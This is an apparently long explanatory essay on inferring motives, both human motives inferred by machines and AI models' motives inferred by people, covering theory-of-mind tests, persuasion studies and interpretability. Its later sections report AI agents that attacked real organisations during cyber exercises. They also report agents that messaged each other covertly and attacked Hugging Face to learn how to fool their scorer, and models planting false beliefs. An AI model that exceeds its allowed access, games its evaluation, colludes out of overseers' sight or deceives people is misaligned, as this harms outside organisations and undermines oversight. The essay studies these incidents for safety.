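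*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks with known goals to learn how people behave, including the mistakes they make, and then infers their goals in other tasks. This is a sensible approach, because it is hard to infer people's goals without knowing their mistakes, or their mistakes without knowing their goals. But it assumes that people go wrong in similar ways in both sets of tasks, and that they are actually pursuing the goals treated as known. For example, if an aunt rated 2,200 at chess loses to her nephew on purpose, a computer that assumes she is trying to win would wrongly conclude that she is terrible at chess.

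### Speech and regret

One could also ask Smith. If he says the next morning that he wishes he hadn't bought the chocolate, most people would take that as good evidence that buying it was a mistake. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, his remark is just another action. A perverse Smith who wants hives would also say the opposite of what he wants. The remark helps only if the interpreter assumes that people usually mean what they say.

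That assumption is far easier to accept than a complete theory of human irrationality, and it makes a lot of evidence usable at once. But Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, note that people often don't state what they really want. Behaviour can also mislead. People may click on more links on a website when they can't find what they are looking for, so a system that treats every click as a sign of interest would make the website worse. An interpreter can compare what people say with what they do, but it needs a further assumption to decide which to believe when the two conflict.

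### The assumptions people share

The same theorem applies when people interpret one another, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Gorman and Armstrong give an example that seems too obvious to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, people get many such assumptions from their own case. They can understand Smith without a theory of temptation because they have felt the same temptation at a checkout themselves.

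A machine has no such experience to draw on, unless its designers manage to give it something like human drives. It can still get the assumptions from people. Programmers supply some of them, perhaps without noticing, when they label data or correct errors that seem obvious. Gorman and Armstrong think that no one could write out every assumption by hand, and that people will have to give machines at least some labelled examples.

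Language models can also learn about human motives from writing in which people explain, excuse and regret what they did. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms this writing is only more behaviour, and a machine could reproduce all of it without treating any of it as true. But developers who train a model to interpret people as people interpret one another are assuming that human judgements about motives are mostly right, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. The model may then learn human mistakes too, including people's tendency to overlook their own biases.

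Aliens watching people through a telescope would have neither our experience nor our writing to draw on, and we would have the same problem watching them. We could reach an answer about their motives by assuming that they plan as we do, but we would have no independent reason to trust it.

### Looking inside, or settling for less

An interpreter who can examine the subject's mind has more evidence than behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted the money or Bob. But that reader would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain have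 no labels.

Other researchers accept that they may never find the true motive and ask what an interpreter can do without it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that a machine can learn to perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own standard, even if it never works out what that standard is. Similarly, an apprentice cook may learn to rest meat before carving without knowing why.

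*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similar aim for games in which one player responds to another. The machine looks for a reward function that would lead the second player to respond roughly as the true one would, but this can be impossible if the machine has seen the players use only one pair of strategies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the idea to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which its behaviour also reveals only partly. An interpreter works out the range of actions the agent might take in a new situation, instead of choosing one set of beliefs. In Alice's case, an observer who couldn't tell which motive she had could then at least prepare for both.

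A machine with a less ambitious aim can still influence people a great deal. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that chose one of 1,000 videos each day for each of 150 imaginary users. Some features of the videos appealed to the users' preferences, and others exploited weaknesses such as susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system with information about both got users to finish about 77% of the videos it chose, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. When the system always chose the video a user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% but were better off.

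Two other systems started with partial knowledge, one of users' preferences and the other of their weaknesses. They were equally good at getting people to watch because the simulation gave preferences and weaknesses the same effect on viewing. A real company that looked only at its viewing figures might also be unable to tell whether its system had learned what people enjoy or what they find hard to resist.

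## Since 2023: how well language models understand people

Since 2023, researchers have been testing how much language models have learned about motives from people's written explanations of them. They began with tests psychologists had designed for children.

### False-belief tests

In the usual false-belief test for children, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models stories of this kind. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote forty new ones, to keep the models from relying on stories in their training text. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

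Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed in 2023 how fragile such success could be. In one familiar story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, an older model, could solve this story. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognise that the woman would now believe it contained popcorn.

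In 2025, Pi and colleagues argued that models made many of these errors because they misunderstood transparent bags rather than beliefs. When they spelled out what transparency implied, many of the errors disappeared. This is plausible, since a language model learns about transparent bags only from text. But stating in the story that the woman can see the popcorn also comes close to giving away the answer.

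In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other non-literal speech. But psychologists had published many of these tests years earlier, so the training text probably included them. When Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

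Natalie Shapira and colleagues named their 2024 paper *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could respond to its questioner's posture instead. A model might likewise respond to familiar wording without working out what anyone believes. This is the behaviour-reading objection to the ape experiments, applied to language models. Three studies from 2026 tried to avoid this problem by making models act on what they inferred.

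### Games against an opponent that adapts

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play games against a computer. In the *inspection game*, the player acts as an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, and the computer acts as an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The computer's program tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for what its own past choices had led the employee to expect.

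Each game lasted 150 rounds. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Player | Ordinary instructions | Had to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

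With ordinary instructions, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, so the employer could anticipate it very easily. When it had to predict the employer's choice first, it worked in about 40% of rounds and earned much more. But better predictions can't fully explain the improvement across models. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, and Gemini's predictions were worse than chance even though its payoff rose. Groups that changed their choices more often also tended to earn more, so some models may have gained mainly by becoming harder to predict.

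To find the strategies behind the choices, Sohail and colleagues then fitted formulas for several kinds of player, including one who simply repeats choices that have been well rewarded and one who predicts the employer from its past behaviour. The most sophisticated formula, *influence play*, describes someone who also considers how her choices will affect what the employer does. It gave the best fit for both people and GPT-5. However, simulated players with the settings estimated for GPT-5 changed their choice in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 had done so in 53%, so the formula evidently leaves out something that GPT-5 was doing.

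Rock-paper-scissors separates the levels of reasoning more clearly. If a woman has played rock several times, an opponent who tracks her choices will play paper. If she expects this, she will play scissors, and an opponent who expects that will play rock. She does best by thinking exactly one step further than her opponent. People played 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned to different depths, while each run of a model faced only one of the three. For the models, the researchers replaced the three options with the letters J, Q and Z, because models favour some of the usual words.

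GPT-5 beat the human average against all three programs, and its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than each program, whereas people did so reliably only against the simplest. But the conditions favoured the models, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to remember what had happened and choose within three seconds. Players who more often judged their opponent's depth of reasoning correctly did not reliably score higher.

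A model only has to state a prediction once to answer a question about a story. In these games, it had to base its own choice on the prediction and revise the prediction as the opponent adapted, and it couldn't copy its next move from a story in its training text. But the players already knew from the rules what their opponents wanted, so although GPT-5 seems to have worked out what the employer expected, it never had to work out the employer's goal.

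### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can keep their own knowledge separate from someone else's. (Sally and Anne are the characters in a well-known false-belief test.) Two copies of the same model play people with different jobs, such as a tailor and a surgeon. They see the same four words, cannot communicate, and win only if they choose the same word. They need a *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling: an option each player chooses because they expect the other to choose it.

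In one game the words were "scalpel", "fabric", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what.

| What the players know | Word the researchers expected |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle |

When only the tailor knows both jobs, he should pass over "fabric", because the surgeon has no reason to think of it. The surgeon should expect this and choose "scalpel". When neither knows the other's job, both should ignore their own jobs and choose the word unrelated to either.

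Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always reached the expected word when at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other models reached it in only about 20 to 30% of games. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most models almost always failed without that instruction and coordinated in 10 to 30% of games with it.

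The models' written reasoning shows what went wrong. Many models wrote as if the other player shared their private knowledge, or chose the word that suited their own job. Sarah the chimpanzee may have made a similar mistake when she expected a man to be as strong as she was. In many other games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word. A question about a story would not have revealed that failure, because the model could have answered it correctly. Story questions also rarely give the model private knowledge that it has to set aside.

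One reason for caution about the scores is that Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how often a human pair would choose the expected word. A surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" on the list might guess that her partner works with cloth, which would make "stitches" a sensible choice. Most of the models were also much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the scenarios and graded the reasoning as well as playing. The claim that only the most advanced models can do this therefore depends heavily on one model.

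### Giving someone a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, required a model to give someone a false belief without talking, whereas in the usual false-belief test it reads about someone who acquires one. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model could let her see it in the kitchen, send her out and then move it. Some goals concerned what one person believes about another's belief, and some tasks combined two or three such goals.

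The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Six models attempted all of them, and forty people split them, with one person per task. For each task, the models also read a story that ended in the same situation, then answered questions about it. The next table covers the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Produced the right beliefs | Answered the questions correctly |
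|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | less than 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions best but succeeded in only about a third of the tasks that required it to act. A plan has to satisfy every condition at once, whereas a model can answer questions one at a time. For example, moving Olivia out of the kitchen might undo a belief about her that someone else was supposed to hold. Scores on the questions therefore greatly overstated what most of these models could do.

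GPT-5 was an exception. It produced the right beliefs in 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and Slater and colleagues don't know why. It was also the only model that clearly beat the human participants, although its success varied more between settings than theirs did. The participants may have done less well than they could have, since they were paid volunteers with no particular reason to care about the outcome.

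Both people and models were better at giving someone a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for AI safety, but note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The signal seems weak in any case. Giving someone a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something from her, and a model's difficulty with a task doesn't show that it would be reluctant to try.

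The characters in these tasks had no aims of their own and went wherever the model sent them. Slater and colleagues say that their results don't show how models would handle desires or intentions. A real Olivia might go back to the kitchen because she wanted coffee, and a plan that didn't allow for this would fail.

### Centaur

Another test is whether a model can predict what real people chose. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had released publicly. They used Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had written out in ordinary language, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Training changed only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and counted only errors in predicting people's choices.

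Binz and colleagues scored the resulting model, Centaur, with the logarithmic penalty that developers use in pre-training. Its average penalty was 0.44 on people whose choices it had not seen in training, which means it typically assigned a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 0.64, to the choice a person made. The table converts the other results in the same way. The rows are not comparable with one another because some tasks offer more options than others.

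| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| The story around the task | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| A third option | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

The new story had magic carpets instead of spaceships in search of treasure, but the choices had the same structure. Centaur therefore can't have relied only on the wording of the experiments it was trained on. Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to choose, although it wasn't trained on response times.

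One experiment asked people to guess what another player would do in simple economic games. In the participants' place, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time, even though the artificial player's choices had similar statistics. The people in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict. Binz and colleagues present this as a sign that Centaur is like a person. It also suggests that a machine trained to think like people may share their trouble predicting minds that work differently.

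The study appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), and critics disputed that Centaur had captured cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism by which people make choices, and the same training could fit choices that no human had made. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a close match with human choices shows that the model works like the mind.

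As its critics say, Centaur on its own is like Dennett's Martian and can forecast what people do without explaining why. But its forecasts can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another language model to generate a strategy that people might be using, which was to count the favourable ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie.

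This rule predicted people's choices better than three standard theories did, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers revised the rule so that it combined both considerations, and the new version, which anyone can read and test, predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

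Even so, this strategy explains only how people combined the ratings, because the experimenters assumed that people wanted the better product. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards also applies to Centaur, since predicting people's choices can't by itself establish what they want.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion might seem better evidence, because a good persuader usually finds out what matters to a listener. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In most of them, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

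The AI models shifted opinions 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In another experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

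When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The most likely explanation for the AI's advantage is that it made more factual claims, which requires little insight into the listener. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims per conversation very closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

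With 37 claims, a persuader has a good chance of mentioning something that matters to the listener, even without knowing what that is. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason more claims work better, though their data can't distinguish it from other explanations. A long list may also just make a case look strong. In the experiments on opinions, the models had instructions to rely on information with every listener.

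Even a listener's sense of being understood is poor evidence that an AI understands them. Listeners felt less understood by the slower, briefer AI, though it used the same models under tighter limits. The results don't show that models lack insight either, because they did as well as the coached debaters when they used about as many words. A better test would have the AI talk briefly with two listeners, then choose one of several arguments for each. If it understood them, its choices should work better than the same two arguments swapped.

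### Motives that models read well and badly

Models probably do best when a motive is conventional or the text states it. A speaker who says "lovely weather" in a downpour isn't trying to report on the weather, and human writing contains many remarks of this kind, which may be why GPT-4 did so well on irony. Thilo Hagendorff tested GPT-4 in 2024 with a story in which a burglar asks where something is, and Keller and Eisenmann report that the model could work out how to deceive him. The word "burglar" implies what the man wants, so the model only had to work out what he would believe.

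Models seem to do worse when they have to remember that someone else lacks information they have. In the word game, a model playing the tailor knew the surgeon's goal, because it was the same as its own, but often misjudged how the surgeon would pursue it. Outside a game, the same mistake could lead a model to misread someone's motive. Suppose a woman asks for directions to a shop that closed last month. A model that forgot she might not know this could conclude that she was interested in the empty building, when she only wanted to buy shoes.

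People also leave their motives unsaid. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may want a better letter, or may hope to be talked out of sending it. Sohail and colleagues mention earlier evidence that chatbots sometimes give inappropriate or harmful replies because they miss subtle cues in what users write. This suggests that models misread some unstated motives, but it doesn't show how often, or which ones they misread most.

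None of the three studies from 2026 kept an action the same and varied only the motive, as Buttelmann and colleagues did when a person tugged at the lid of an empty box. A similar test for models would be easy to write. For example, an aunt loses a chess game to her nephew, and a remark several pages earlier shows either that she meant to lose or that she had a fever. The model then has to predict what she will do when he asks for another game. To test more than reading comprehension, researchers could replace the story with a game in which the model plays against her. Most of the models in these studies, including GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

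### Knowing a motive without sharing it

A model that passed every such test would know what people want, but it might not want the same things. A con man who invents a sick child has to understand his victim's kindness very well, and he uses that understanding to take her money.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that nearly any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at finding means to ends, could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He imagines machines whose only goal is to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. Such a machine might still study human motives closely if people could switch it off.

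One argument for the thesis comes from Hume, who held that beliefs don't move people to act unless they also want something. Learning that a man is afraid of dogs gives a machine a reason to keep dogs away from him only if it wants to spare him the fear, and a machine that wanted to rob him would have a reason to bring a dog.

The 2026 experiments partly fit this picture. Slater and colleagues' models used the same skills to inform people and to mislead them, depending on the goal they were given. Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued for whatever policy the researchers assigned. But this isn't strong evidence for Bostrom's thesis, because the models may have had the same underlying aim in every task, which was to follow instructions.

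Some philosophers reply that no one can fully understand certain motives and remain indifferent to them. They argue that anyone who really understood what agony is like would see that it is bad and have a reason to stop it, and that a rational being would then be moved to do so, at least a little. This seems to be the best objection to the thesis, because if it is right, a machine that came to understand people better would also care about them more.

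Bostrom answers that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning yet lack whatever it takes to respond to them. This is convincing as long as understanding means predicting what people do and naming their goals. The Martian with no sense of hearing could predict exactly which passage of a record a woman would play again, and a machine might likewise know everything people will do to escape pain without grasping why pain is worth escaping. The objection may still be right about what it is like to have a motive, but a machine wouldn't need that kind of understanding to deceive people or get the better of them.

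The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, and gives no reason to think that training will often produce a machine that understands people but doesn't care about them. A language model learns about kindness from the same text that gives it kind characters to imitate, so its knowledge and motives may be less independent in practice than in principle. The models trained on insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, which suggests that knowledge and motives may be linked in the case of malice too.

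AI agents have acted against their developers' wishes, and ignorance of those wishes is only one possible reason. If a model can correctly describe what its developers want, they learn something about its knowledge, but they still need other evidence to find out what it will try to do.

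## Since 2023: how well people understand the motives of language models

To find out what a language model will try to do, people can watch how it behaves, question it, read its chain of thought or examine the activity inside its network. All of these methods assume that the model has motives, but some theories of desire imply that it has none.

### Whether a machine can want anything

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, ask what the main theories of desire imply about *language agents*, which combine a language model with written records of its observations, goals and plans. Their examples come from Smallville, a simulated village where one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

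According to the most popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner easily qualifies as having a desire on this theory. It also qualifies under Dennett's intentional stance, because it is hard to explain the conversations without mentioning the party.

On the stricter *hedonic theory*, an agent desires something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to have happened. If machines feel nothing, they would have no desires, however they behave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person might want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They add that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had desires while we were still unsure whether they were conscious.

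Even if the hedonic theory is right about the word "desire", something explains why the party planner spoke to every resident, and an interpreter can be right or wrong about what does. The theory matters much more to whether cancelling the party would be bad for the planner.

The villagers are unusually easy to interpret because each one's goals are written as sentences in a file. If a language model has goals of its own, they are encoded somewhere in its billions of parameters.

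### Chalmers's proposal

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to derive an AI system's beliefs and desires from its computations and surroundings. He starts from radical interpretation, and his approach is closest to Lewis's version because Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact about the person being interpreted. For an AI system, the interpreter can instead use its computations, which developers can record in full.

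The surroundings matter because identical computations can be about different things. The same program could control the heating in a kitchen and in a greenhouse. Nothing in the program determines whether a copy's readings are about the kitchen or the greenhouse, so an interpreter has to look at where its sensor is.

Chalmers is interested in *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He thinks knowing which concepts are active in a system does not establish which attitudes it has. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even knowing the complete proposition is not enough to identify the motive. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or be working out what would follow if one happened.

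Chalmers avoids arguing about whether machines have minds by using a broader category, *generalized* propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70, whether or not it has a mental life. He expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories as they learn more.

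His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He thinks at least partial progress is possible, but notes that existing research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. A log of beliefs alone would be of limited use for identifying a motive. A system's goals may also be inactive. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network may likewise store a goal in its parameters that appears in its activity only when triggered.

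### Watching what it does

Behaviour is the most obvious evidence of a model's motives, and testers can collect far more of it from a model than from an animal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had the model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

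Fewer runs might have missed the problem. If each run had the same 9/43 chance (about 21%) of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To get similar evidence about a chimpanzee, a zoologist would have to put it in the same situation 43 times without it remembering any of the earlier times.

But the count isn't enough to tell why the model did it. The model may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, or known they were real and carried on in order to finish. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards implies that no number of runs could settle this without some assumption about how the model turns goals into actions.

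Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the test.

### Asking it

People can also ask a model why it acted, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computer during a cybersecurity exercise. According to the trade publication SC Media, Anthropic later questioned the model about the break-in. The model described the computer as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. It never said that the computer probably belonged to an unrelated organisation.

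These answers agree fairly well with the model's reasoning at the time. Only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, all close together, included the possibility that the computer belonged to an outsider. Still, someone who read only the answers would not have learned that the model had considered this.

A person can try to remember a past action, but a language model doesn't remember an earlier run unless someone gives it the record, which it then interprets much as an outsider would. Its answer may also come from something other than the record, as when Claude Opus 4 completed a sentence about its secret goal with paperclips. And a model that had deceived people to reach a goal would have the same reason to deceive them when they asked about it. Self-reports are therefore most useful when an interpreter can compare them with evidence from the time of the action.

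### Reading its chain of thought

A model's chain of thought provides evidence about its motives. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can work through a hard problem in text, as a person uses scratch paper. If the answer depends on those intermediate steps, a reader can follow them and may see a plan before the model carries it out.

This works only as long as the model needs to write out its reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads Astra's reasoning to catch problems is less likely to catch them.

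OpenAI's finding is a bad sign for people trying to interpret models, because more capable models may need to write down less of what they work out. But the finding is a comparison between two models, and it doesn't imply that Astra's reasoning is useless as evidence.

Developers could also spoil this evidence by accident. If they penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, training might remove the cheating or only the mention of it, and the developers couldn't tell which by reading the chain of thought.

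### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find what a model represents, whether or not it appears in the model's output. They can record the activity of every neuron but have found it hard to say what that activity means. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as a neuron for cats, and soon gave up on that hope.

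In 2023, researchers had more success with combinations of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 are active together, that might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 might mean "chair" and 2 and 3 "bread". This would let a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. The researchers used smaller AI programs to find these combinations, which they call *features*, and got clear results from a very simple model.

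The method worked much less well on full-sized models. Different teams that mapped the same model reported different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. When researchers tried features on practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

The simplest of these methods is a *linear probe*. Suppose a network has only three neurons, and their average activity on texts about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To test a new text, a researcher multiplies each neuron's activity by its average on cat texts and adds the results. Activity of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores about 0.83, which suggests the text is about cats, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08.

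A probe for deception would work in the same way, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the model might be planning to deceive someone, reading a crime novel, or deciding to be honest. As in Chalmers's problem, the probe detects the concept of deception, but an interpreter also needs to know the model's attitude towards it.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on *verbalizable* representations, which a model could put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the paper's main tool, the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each input number of a calculation would change each output number. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts, then uses the average to translate activity partway through the network into words. This may let a reader see a concept that the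 model is using but hasn't written.

The readings are noisy because the lens gives every position equal weight and some positions distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a table for each, and mostly ignores clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the result preliminary.

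A lens that translates a model's internal activity into words may fail to capture motives formed through reward-based training. If training gave a model a goal that no human word describes, the lens could only produce the nearest available words. The imagined chimpanzee was similarly limited when it tried to explain the field researcher using the ideas it had.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model they can understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata claimed that most neurons can be understood after all. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was doubtful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and his colleagues published in December 2025, had already explained that his team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering and would instead choose specific safety problems and measure whether its methods helped. Even if Cammarata is right, a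 complete dictionary of neurons would not be enough to identify a motive, for the same reason that "kill" and "humans" are not enough.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes in his December 2026 statement that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect unwanted aims that a model doesn't write down and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research. One of his reasons is that chains of thought may become less informative. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking".

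### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The most detailed public investigation of this kind concerns an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag by using one specified weakness in a target program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

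In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of a model for their analysis.

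The investigators relied mainly on about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that they recovered from the agents' shared message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not question or rerun the unreleased model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore had to infer the motive mainly from behaviour and written reasoning.

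#### The motive they inferred

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, contrary to their intention, the specified weakness can't yield the flag for 30 to 40% of the targets. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without using the weakness.

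They didn't think this would be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer decided.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Anyone who assumed the agents knew this would find the attack baffling. It makes sense only if the agents had a false belief, so the investigators had to attribute to them a belief that they themselves thought was false, as a child must do to pass the false-belief test.

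Wijk and colleagues rejected the obvious rival explanation, that the agents were mainly trying to steal the answers, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were sure that no legitimate solution existed. They also had an AI model label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
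|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the AI model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and say the two reasons were often hard to separate, since the records might also reveal something about the scorer. The percentages support "mainly", but a substantial minority of agents may have been looking for answers.

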